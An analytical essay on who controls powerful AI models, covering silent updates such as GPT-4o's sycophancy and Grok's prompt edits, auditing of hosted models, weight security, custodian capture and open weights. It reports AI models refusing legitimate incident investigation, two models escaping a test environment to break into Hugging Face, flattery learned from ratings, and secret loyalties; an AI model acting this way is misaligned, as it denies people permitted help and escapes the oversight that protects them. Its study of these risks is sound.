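In April 2025, OpenAI had to repair GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company rolled out an update on 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, and VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported delusions.

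OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's flattery to its training. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several measures and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes reward a chatbot for agreeing with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this score and other changes had together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

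By Sunday the company could see from users' feedback and its own data that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had a partial fix within four days of the start of the rollout and a full one after about five.

OpenAI could have avoided the problem, since some of its expert testers had felt that the new model was slightly off. The company released it anyway because the formal tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked it. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Afterwards it promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to block releases over behaviour problems, and to tell users about even small changes.

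If OpenAI had released the flattering version of ChatGPT as open weights, it could not have fixed the copies people had downloaded. But nobody can change a downloaded copy without the holder's knowledge either. A clinic that tests a downloaded model in March can be sure it is using the same one in April, whereas OpenAI changed ChatGPT for its users three times in five days.

A powerful customer can get similar stability from a closed model by running the model on its own machines. Anthropic told a court that it could not reach Claude on the US government's classified systems, which implies that it could not update that copy either. If the company discovered a dangerous fault, that copy would be repaired only if the defence department agreed to install the fix.

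### Grok's changing instructions

Musk's company xAI has repeatedly had to explain changes to Grok, which answers questions on his social network, X. In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone and that Musk was not involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The company removed the line once users pointed it out.

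Babuschkin took the episode as proof that it was right to leave the prompt open to inspection. But The Decoder (2025) noted that the prompt also told Grok never to display it, which Babuschkin said was only to stop the text from appearing in answers by accident.

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's instructions again, and it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed, and xAI fixed the problem within hours. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI blamed an unauthorised modification by someone who had bypassed its review process. The company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. As heise's *Manipulation of the system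 prompt* pointed out, it did not explain how one person could have had such extensive access unnoticed.

xAI itself authorized the changes to Grok that July. In June, after Grok said that right-wing violence in America was deadlier than left-wing violence, Musk complained that it was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. PolitiFact reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages. xAI said the cause was an update to the code around the model, which was active for 16 hours and made Grok echo extremist posts by users.

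In its explanation, xAI quoted an instruction not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison could not find that line in the history of xAI's published prompts. The company was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, so the omission may have been careless, but anyone relying on the public record would have missed an instruction that xAI itself blamed.

Users also noticed that Grok 4, released that month, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. The Decoder found no instruction to do this in its official prompt, which called for sources representing all sides. In an explanation Willison quotes, xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions and had looked for its maker's instead. The company added an instruction to answer independently of Musk's stated beliefs and posted the change on GitHub. The explanation is plausible,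 but a secret loyalty to Musk could look the same to outsiders.

The published prompts helped outsiders investigate. Reporters at The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under the instructions xAI had used at different times, and concluded that the company had systematically pushed the answers to the right. In an example that The Decoder describes, Grok was asked whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. It avoided the question under the May instructions but answered directly under the July ones. If the weights stay the same, a test like this isolates the effect of the instructions, but it can't reproduce the effect of code or prompts that the company never published.

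According to xAI, insiders made the February and May changes, while the July changes followed a public promise by the owner. Outsiders can't check who edited a prompt. They noticed these changes because the chatbot repeated its instructions or behaved very strangely, and a more careful custodian could prevent both.

### How much a silent change could achieve

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler kind of change. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups, each of which used a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the researchers had secretly set the chatbot to argue against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and people in one of them then had a single conversation with an AI that openly tried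 to change their minds.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments, in which participants have to have an openly persuasive conversation, probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into one.

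Other research suggests why the covert version was so weak. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI persuaded people better than champion debaters did, mainly because it could quickly supply more information. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A chatbot that has to wait for a subject to arise, and then hide its purpose, can't present large numbers of facts quickly. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues more broadly that the large effects in studies have not appeared in real politics.

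The experiment is better evidence against a large covert effect than for a small one. With about 1,000 people in each group, a simple comparison of averages would have a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow this margin, but the true effect could still be close to zero or noticeably above the estimate.

A very small effect could matter to a custodian with a billion users. Suppose they are evenly divided on an issue and the company wants them all on one side. The experimental chatbot argued only against people's existing views, so the 1-point shift would apply to the 500 million who disagree with the company. Five million of them would change sides, enough to reverse a vote that the company's side would otherwise lose by less than one percentage point. This assumes that the effect is real and carries over to users outside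 an experiment, and that the users vote.

A company could also keep going for years and cover many issues, though nobody knows whether the effects would accumulate or fade. Each issue would give users and journalists another chance to notice. People may have firmer opinions on economic policy than on, say, a local candidate they have barely heard of.

Leaving information out may influence people differently from arguing with them. The February instruction to Grok removed sources and added no arguments. Someone who asks which public figures spread misinformation wants an answer, and may have no opinion for the chatbot to overcome. The experiment didn't test this kind of change.

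A captured custodian could also do harm without changing anyone's mind. It could use the method Anthropic announced for Fable 5 to give worse help to a rival's engineers or to lawyers suing the company. A few poor answers at the right moment could do more damage than weeks of political hints, and the victims might blame their own work.

### Fingerprints and published instructions

A company could make silent changes harder by publishing its full instructions and a fingerprint of the weights. A standard formula, called a cryptographic hash, computes this fingerprint, a short string of characters, from the file. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same string. Anyone who downloads an open model can compute the string and confirm that the developer released that file.

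A fingerprint would have shown that OpenAI replaced GPT-4o's weights in April 2025, but not that the new weights made the model flatter users. It would have missed the changes to Grok's instructions, which didn't alter the weights. It would also miss a steering vector, an altered filter, or a secret loyalty trained into the model before the company computed the fingerprint.

Publishing the instructions partly closes this gap. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude chat service, with an archive going back to 2024, and in April 2026 Willison called it the only major AI company to do so. xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, still listed its own collection on GitHub that August. But users have to trust that the published text is complete and current, and xAI's was not in July 2025. A complete record would also have to include any text the service inserts only for certain people or subjects.

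Users of a closed service never receive the file, so they can't compute the fingerprint themselves and have to take the company's word that it still matches. They can try to work out from the answers which model they are using. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) formalizes this problem. A provider advertises one model but may serve a smaller, compressed or fine-tuned one, and the auditor has to detect the substitution without accusing honest providers.

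*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes one way to check whether a service is running the genuine model. The auditor might generate 99 answers to a question from the genuine weights, then rank the service's answer among them by a numerical score. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so over many questions the ranks should spread out evenly. If they bunch together, the service is probably running something else.

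This works for an open model on someone else's machines, because the auditor can download the genuine weights. For a closed model, only the custodian has them. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many existing techniques depend on access that users of hosted models lack. Users can still save a closed model's answers at launch and compare later ones with them. This may reveal a change, but it can't show whether the launch version was honest.

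*CertClaim* (2026) points out that common tests can also raise false alarms. They compare a service with one reference set-up, so an honest provider that changes its configuration can appear to have swapped the model. A dishonest provider can hide by substituting the altered model only at random, or by targeting a narrow subject. If a change affects 0.03% of traffic, as Anthropic estimated for Fable 5's hidden safeguard, an auditor who sends 1,000 typical requests has only a 26% chance of triggering it.

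Auditors are more likely to find a problem if they ask about the subjects they suspect, but a chatbot that remembers its users may give an auditor and a voter different answers. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tried to account for this in the study behind *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Just before the 2026 US midterm elections, 160 people in five states asked election questions from their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated the answers for partisan slant. This method can uncover personalised bias that a test from a new account would miss, but it can't establish whether the company intended it.

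Hardware may eventually let users check more for themselves. Some processors can sign a statement of the software they have loaded, and a user's computer can verify the signature. The statement would have to cover the prompts, filters and routing as well as the weights, and users would have to trust the chip's maker. Until then, checking a closed model's fingerprint requires an independent auditor with access to the machines that serve the public. The auditor would have to arrive unannounced or monitor the machines continuously, because an employee can undo a change to the system prompt in minutes.

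## Guarding a few sites, and how many custodians there should be

Auditors and guards have an easier job when a model's weights are in only a few places. A custodian can protect a handful of data centres with fences, locks and alarms, but nobody can guard a file that thousands of people have downloaded. This is a good argument for closed custody if the threat is a burglar or a hacker, but a much weaker one if it is someone who can order the guards to let them in.

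### What the guards are up against

For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, sorted into nine groups. Four groups cover conventional hacking, such as exploiting faulty software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. The others include attacks through suppliers, physical break-ins, and the bribery or blackmail of staff.

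Some of these attacks are cheap. A USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a computer costs as little as $180. Thieves posing as overnight cleaners once installed keystroke recorders on computers at a London bank, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. RAND stresses that strong defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another, so a company with flawless software could still lose its weights to an intruder posing as a cleaner.

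RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Not specified |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | 2 |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | 4 |
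| 5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations | 8 |

The size of the weights helps the defender because, at level 4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that store them. If a model fills two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to copy it, which gives the security team time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought limits on output extremely useful, while others expected them to achieve little and severely hamper legitimate work. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some wanting to cut the number to the low tens.

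In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Their help makes sense if the attacker is a foreign state, but it also brings the custodian's own government closer to the weights, which is a problem if that government is the threat.

### Where the leading developers stand

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, which include stronger controls against the theft of weights. (Anthropic's numbering does not match RAND's.) The same month, it amended a footnote in its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the security standard. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. The policy counts insiders as sophisticated if they have, or can request, access to the systems that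 process the weights, so the standard leaves out the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic may well have controls against these employees too, but it did not promise that they would be enough.

Public evidence about current security is thin. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the Financial Times cited two people who put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) says the same assessments placed both companies below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, so the exact level is uncertain.

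Anthropic's own statements are firmer evidence, since the company had little commercial reason to make them. As Faisal recounts, the company called its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 not good enough in its August 2026 risk report. It still treated two kinds of attacker as out of scope: sophisticated insiders, and states that string together previously unknown software flaws. It added that no other leading developer could stop such attackers either.

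Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that AI companies are trying to improve their security by recruiting from American intelligence agencies, reportedly including the CIA in OpenAI's case. These recruits know how foreign spies work, but they can't refuse a valid legal order from their own government.

Guarding the weights perfectly would not protect all of a company's secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the techniques that make AI systems better, which are scattered across code, documents and people's memories. An employee can pass on some of them in a brief conversation. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. A microphone could pick up an idea that would help a rival build a similar model, even though it can't copy terabytes of weights.

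Some OpenAI employees raised security concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Researchers interviewed in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) saw the bugging device as a reason for tighter controls on what employees can access. Such controls would make espionage harder, and a rival that obtained the ideas would still need chips and data to train a model with them. Guarding a few sites can therefore slow the spread of dangerous abilities without stopping it.

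### People the guards have to let in

Suppose a chief executive wants a private team to use the company's best model without safeguards. The security staff receive a properly signed request, and the access system records an authorised user. No files leave the building, so a theft alarm does not go off. The fences and locks work as intended, and they block outsiders who might have intervened.

The 38 attacks RAND lists include one that involves disloyal leaders, "organizationally approved access", in which some or all of an organisation's executives knowingly let the attacker in, perhaps for money. But RAND wrote its recommendations for companies to carry out themselves, and limited them to preventing the theft, copying or imitation of weights. They do not address an executive who misuses a model without taking its weights.

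Some of the measures for the higher levels could restrain an executive. Level 4 calls for vetting investors and other people with influence, and for a security team that can refuse when other parts of the company press it to compromise. At level 5, nobody may enter the most sensitive areas unsupervised. Like internal logs, these rules restrain a chief executive only if the chief executive can't dismiss whoever enforces them. Davidson and colleagues want security that holds against even the most senior insiders, and requiring several people's consent is one way to attempt it.

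A state can also use its legal powers to gain access. Guards have to admit an official with a warrant, and encryption does not help if the company must hand over the key. States can also work through suppliers. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and for decades had access to the classified messages of dozens of countries that used them. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state trying to steal weights in secret, but RAND warns that companies will find their weights significantly harder to protect if their own country's intelligence services have a history of domestic operations.

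If legal orders fail, a government can send soldiers. On the day of Myanmar's coup in 2021, the army sent soldiers to break into data centres across the country, and they held employees who resisted at gunpoint. RAND expects a military takeover of a site to be enormously costly for the attacker and likely to provoke retaliation. That should deter most foreign governments, but a government seizing a building in its own capital has less retaliation to fear.

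Keeping a model's weights at only a few sites makes them harder to steal but easier for an army to seize. RAND advises companies to keep copies on a small number of closely monitored systems, because a thief could take any copy that has been forgotten. But large data centres are hard to hide and impossible to move at short notice. Davidson and colleagues note that just 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. A force that small might hold two or three data centres, but it could not search thousands of offices for downloaded copies.

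The soldiers might still not get a working model. RAND's experts strongly favoured confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted even while a chip is using them. If the keys were in another country, whoever seized the building couldn't decrypt the weights. This protects a company that refuses to cooperate, but it doesn't help if the company's leaders support the coup or the government can make them surrender the keys.

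### Leaks and captures with several custodians

Spreading powerful models among several custodians would make it harder to capture every custodian, but weights could leak from more places. A simple model shows how these risks change with the number of custodians, n. All its probabilities are invented for illustration and refer to the same fixed period.

Each custodian has a 2% chance, t, of leaking its weights and a 5% chance, c, of being captured on its own, for example by its chief executive. There is also a 3% chance, s, that a single event, such as a government order, captures every custodian at once. Apart from that common cause, what happens to one custodian does not affect the others.

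All n custodians keep their weights safe with probability (1 − t)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ. All the custodians are captured if the common cause occurs, or if it doesn't and each is captured separately, so the chance of that is s + (1 − s)cⁿ. At least one is captured if the common cause or any separate capture occurs, so the chance of that is 1 − (1 − s)(1 − c)ⁿ.

| Outcome | 1 custodian | 3 custodians | 10 custodians |
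|---|---|---|---|
| At least one leaks its weights | 2.0% | 5.9% | 18.3% |
| All are captured | 7.9% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| At least one is captured | 7.9% | 16.8% | 41.9% |

Moving from one custodian to three more than halves the chance that all of them are captured. Most of the benefit comes from the second custodian, which lowers that chance to 3.2%. Adding seven more brings almost no further reduction, because the common cause accounts for nearly all the remaining risk. Each added custodian also raises the chance of a leak and the chance that at least one custodian is captured.

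Whether three custodians are safer than one therefore depends on how reliably the honest ones can stop a captured one. Suppose that whenever at least one custodian remains honest, the honest ones have a probability p of stopping the others from doing serious harm. With three custodians, the chance of an unchecked capture is about 3.0% + 13.8% × (1 − p), which is lower than the single custodian's 7.9% only if p is above 65%. With ten custodians, p has to exceed about 88% because there are many more captures to stop.

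An honest company might counter a captured one by testing its public models, helping its victims defend themselves, or giving the government a second opinion. It can do much less about the captured company's secret internal use of its own models. If honest companies are usually powerless against such use, adding more custodians mainly adds more opportunities for capture.

Adding custodians cannot bring the risk below 3% while they all answer to the same authority. If three custodians were in three countries, and each government had an independent 3% chance of capturing the one on its territory, the chance that all three were captured would fall to 0.05%, but the chance that at least one was captured would rise to 21.7%. An honest custodian abroad could expose what a captured one was doing, but it might have no legal or practical way to stop it.

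Like a government, a shared supplier could be a common cause, since several companies might rent machines from the same cloud host or depend on the same security supplier. Davidson and colleagues point out that even if an army buys its systems from several manufacturers, those manufacturers may all have used one company's AI to design them. A secret loyalty in that AI could then spread to every system the army bought.

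The model leaves out a great deal, most importantly differences in capability between custodians. If the captured custodian is years ahead, nine honest ones may be unable to find the flaws in its models or resist its attacks, and it might even capture them. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leading developer with superior hacking skills could make its rivals' models secretly loyal to itself. They consider this risky, and more likely if the government supported it or nobody could trace it.

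The model also treats every capture as equally bad, although an owner who slants a chatbot's politics does less harm than one who attempts a coup. Different people might capture different custodians and oppose one another, so even if every custodian were captured, no one person would necessarily control them all. The probabilities would probably also change with the number of custodians. A single custodian might have better guards than ten small ones, but it would also be a more tempting target.

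### Access for one, for some or for everyone

Davidson and colleagues think the risk of a coup is highest when only one actor has access, because no opponent then has similar help. Wider access lets people check one another, but it also makes terrorists or hostile states more likely to acquire the same abilities.

A ban on all use of a model's dangerous abilities can produce the situation it was meant to prevent if most people obey it but someone finds a way round the safeguards. For example, if a company trains its model to refuse all help with hacking, and one executive secretly removes this training, that executive becomes the only person with access to the model's hacking abilities.

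For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing some AI abilities more widely than others. Hacking skills should go first to the people who secure critical systems, while several parties monitor their use, and to others once the most important flaws are fixed. Several government bodies should oversee military research without making it public. A company should share its AI research abilities with employees and outside auditors, so that its leaders cannot give a model a secret loyalty that nobody else has the skill to find. Strategic advice is usually safe enough to share widely, and a plotter would gain a large advantage if nobody else had it.

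This is more useful than a general choice between secrecy and openness, because the balance of risks differs so much between a recipe for a weapon and advice on winning a vote. But one model may have all these abilities. Separating them depends on safeguards that work against both ordinary users and insiders, and someone still has to decide who counts as a trusted defender. Publishing the weights would take that decision away from the custodian, but it would also make it impossible to share some abilities and withhold others.

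### Should there be a single national project?

Some people in American politics want to merge the country's leading AI efforts into one government-backed project. Davidson and colleagues mention a congressional commission that called for an AI equivalent of the Manhattan Project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines the question most fully. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

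One argument for merging is that companies racing one another may neglect safety. A single American project would have no domestic rival, and it might pull far enough ahead of China by pooling the country's chips that it could pause at a dangerous moment. Forethought doubts the gain would be so large. Regulation could slow a race between companies, and competition gives them reasons to find faults in one another's systems. China might also respond by merging its own projects, which could leave the American lead no larger than before.

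Security is another argument for a merger. One project would have fewer systems to protect, more money to spend on them, and better access to government experts. But it could employ as many people and occupy as many buildings as the companies it replaced, and its weights would be more valuable to a spy. In the invented model above, three custodians together have a 5.9% chance of a leak and one has 2.0%. If stronger attacks tripled the single project's chance to 6%, merging would not reduce the risk of a leak.

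The main argument against having a single custodian is that it concentrates power. Davidson and colleagues warn that if one project were far ahead of everyone else, no outsider would have the expertise to check it for secret loyalties. The project could audit itself, but the AI systems it used might have the same loyalties. It would also have less commercial reason to sell its best models, since customers could not go elsewhere. The government and the army would depend on it for all their AI, so one hidden flaw could affect every system they used.

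Forethought adds that the president has limited attention, so the government can't work equally closely with several companies. If there were only one project, the government and the developer would likely become too entangled to check each other independently. A president who wanted to misuse the model would then have to win over only one organisation, and might already have chosen the person who runs it.

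Rising training costs favour fewer developers, but not necessarily just one. Supporters of a merger sometimes argue that these costs make it inevitable, but if a leading model earns more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Governments can also get involved through contracts and partnerships without merging the companies.

Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, and that whether a project is well designed matters more than whether there is one or several. Its essay shares authors with *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the two should not count as independent support for the same conclusion. The essay puts the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%. A reader who thinks such a catastrophe is much more likely has a stronger reason to accept concentrated power in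 exchange for less racing.

The verdict also assumes that the government could provide or require good enough security at several companies. The authors say they are not experts on this, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that companies left to themselves fall well short. That evidence supports compulsory security standards at least as much as it supports a merger.

A project run jointly by several countries might reduce the danger from any one government. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively calls such a project feasible and desirable. In the model, it would be one custodian with a smaller chance of being captured by a single government's order. The protection would depend heavily on where the partners put the machines, because a treaty would not stop the host country's army from occupying the data centre.

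## Whether open weights protect better against a captured custodian

An army that seizes a data centre and the model inside it still can't recall copies of an open model that people around the world have already downloaded. Many critics of closed custody therefore favour open weights. A 2024 essay from Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that the concentration of power in AI "can only be mitigated" by decentralising and democratising access.

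Closed custody fails against a captured custodian, but that does not show that open weights protect better. If a chief executive is using an internal model to plan how to defy the courts, published weights help only if the people with copies can do something about the plan. Publication would also give copies to anyone who wanted to make a virus. Advocates of open weights therefore have to show that publication reduces the danger of capture by enough to justify the extra misuse.

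### What a published copy provides

A newspaper that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can keep using it after the custodian closes the newspaper's account. The custodian also can't read the newspaper's requests or replace the model with one that favors the custodian's owner. Even *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute that mainly discusses the dangers of open models, lists private hosting and a base that providers can't change among their benefits.

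The newspaper can also put the same questions to its own copy of an open model and to the official model. If the official model starts avoiding a scandal that several open models discuss freely, reporters have a reason to investigate. The difference is only a clue, because models also differ for innocent reasons, and an open model may itself be biased or have a secret loyalty.

Open models have already helped one victim of a closed developer's systems. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Hugging Face first tried to use Claude Opus and Fable to investigate, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. A version of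 Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 then helped the company work out what had happened. Nobody had captured OpenAI or Anthropic, but a custodian that wanted to hinder an investigation could make its models refuse in the same way.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos of SaferAI replying that this is overstated. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

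Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made the broader argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), when governments were considering licences for developing powerful models. He reasons that nobody can make a general-purpose model incapable of harm, so the only way to guarantee safety is to confine almost everyone to a restricted service. The few people with the full model would then have far more power than everyone else, including the governments meant to regulate them. Ambitious people would seek posts at the companies holding the models or the agencies issuing the licences. Howard would rather let the whole of society use the best models to find threats and defend against them, since most people would use them to create and protect.

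In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (summer 2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, cites Anthropic's short-lived plan to secretly make Fable 5 less helpful to some AI researchers. He objects less to the decision itself than to the company's assumption that it was entitled to make it. But he doesn't want openness at all costs. He proposes a research commons with public and charitable funding, its own computing power and access to the leading models, though he concedes that it would still have less money than the largest companies.

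In 2023 Howard thought that training a leading model cost about $100 million, which thousands of companies and most governments could afford, so he expected attempts at control to fail. Konwinski puts the cost of a new frontier model in the billions. At that price, fewer organisations can build a rival, which makes the concentration Howard feared more likely but also makes control more feasible.

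A harder problem for both of them is that publishing a model gives the public equal access only to that model, and the custodian can train a better one and keep it private.

### How far behind the open models are

Open models trail closed ones by about three months, according to the most recent estimate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap widens between releases, and Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

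Other measurements put open models further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for overall capability in May 2026, and six to seven months for hacking in October. *How far behind are open models*, a May analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The gap may be smaller on public questions because developers trained their open models on them, deliberately or by accident. But testers often run private questions through outside hosts, and a badly configured host can make an open model look worse than it is.

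All these estimates use closed models that the public can buy. As Raschka notes, the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A captured custodian can use its best internal model regardless of what others publish. If that model is four months ahead of the company's best public one, a three-month lag for open models becomes seven months.

A few months matter little to a newspaper that wants to translate documents or search its archive, but much more in a contest, such as finding the flaws in a ministry's software before an attacker does.

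A gap measured in months can also be misleading when progress comes in jumps. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in a British and American study that July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% for hacking, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

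Three weeks later, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's figures for its new model, GLM-5.3. In those figures, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at turning flaws into working attacks. In October, Epoch AI still placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking overall. An open model can therefore match the custodian's public model at some hacking tasks and still be weaker overall.

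Asawa and Gonzalez argue in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that weaker open models avoid the safety problem but leave power concentrated. Open models as strong as the best closed ones would do more to spread power, they argue, but governments are unlikely to accept them because nobody can enforce safeguards on them. OpenAI took the more cautious option when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), the company approved the release partly because the model was behind the best closed ones, including GPT-5, which OpenAI launched two days later.

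### Who can run a copy

Nobody can recall a downloaded model, but someone may be able to stop the machines that run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At one byte per weight, it would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which would have cost about $875,000 at early 2025 prices. A newspaper that couldn't afford this would have to rent chips from a cloud company, and a government could order that company to close the account.

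Even Moonshot ran short of computing power. It stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 (Krywko, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*).

Smaller models reduce this dependence but are further behind the frontier. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year. A household could own both the model and the machine it runs on, but the model might be a year out of date.

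Publishing a model's weights also doesn't redistribute the chips needed to run it. A custodian with 350,000 chips could run a thousand times as many copies as opponents with 350, even though both have the same weights.

The supply of open models depends on companies continuing to publish them. Meta, which had done more than any other company to popularise open models, released its first closed one in April 2026. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that other developers filled the gap. But the best open models now come from China, so an order from Beijing could end much of the supply.

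People who want to seize or keep power can download the weights too. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open models although the licence forbade it. A ministry with its own data centre can do far more with a download than dissidents with a few rented chips, and it doesn't have to deal with a custodian that might refuse. Anthropic could refuse the US defence department's terms, and Microsoft could cut off some services to the Israeli military, because each company controlled access to what it supplied. A company can't withdraw weights it has already published, even if it objects to how a government uses them.

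An executive could even use an open model to avoid the company's internal logs, though it would probably be weaker than the company's own.

Open weights therefore protect people best when a captured custodian slants its chatbot, spies on its users or closes an opponent's account. They offer much less protection against a coup planned with a secret internal model, because the plotters would have the better model and most of the chips.

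### The case for not banning them yet

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander says he thinks open weights could decide whether people live with AI as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", because a downloaded model is the only kind a user can truly own. He expects that open release probably won't be sustainable in the long term, but he opposes spending political effort on a ban now.

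Alexander's reason is that governments resist paying to prevent disasters but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one has happened. Early action is therefore worth fighting for only when the first disaster would leave no chance to learn from it. He puts a takeover by superintelligent AI in this category, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. He excludes hacking because, although criminals with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, governments would step in long before the internet collapsed.

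He makes a similar argument about biological attacks. The median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism is zero. He reasons that AI will make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that a small attack at that earlier stage would frighten governments into acting.

Alexander acknowledges the strongest objection: attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between those two points. If attempts come at random, on average once every five years, and the interval lasts a year, the chance of getting no warning is about 82%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent. At one a year, the chance of no warning falls to 37%, which is still high if the next attack could start a pandemic.

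A ban after the first attack would also leave existing copies in circulation, so the warning would have to come before anyone published a model that could help with a much larger attack. This matters most in biology, where a defence would take years, according to Anthropic's July statement.

Alexander takes some comfort from the cost of training, because someone who downloads an open model can use it but can't improve it as a leading company could. That limit applies to criminals, but it would also make it harder for the public to use open weights to keep up with a captured custodian.

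### Two losses that may be permanent

A tyranny may be as hard to undo as the release of a model, especially if its leaders have replaced the soldiers and officials who might have turned against them.

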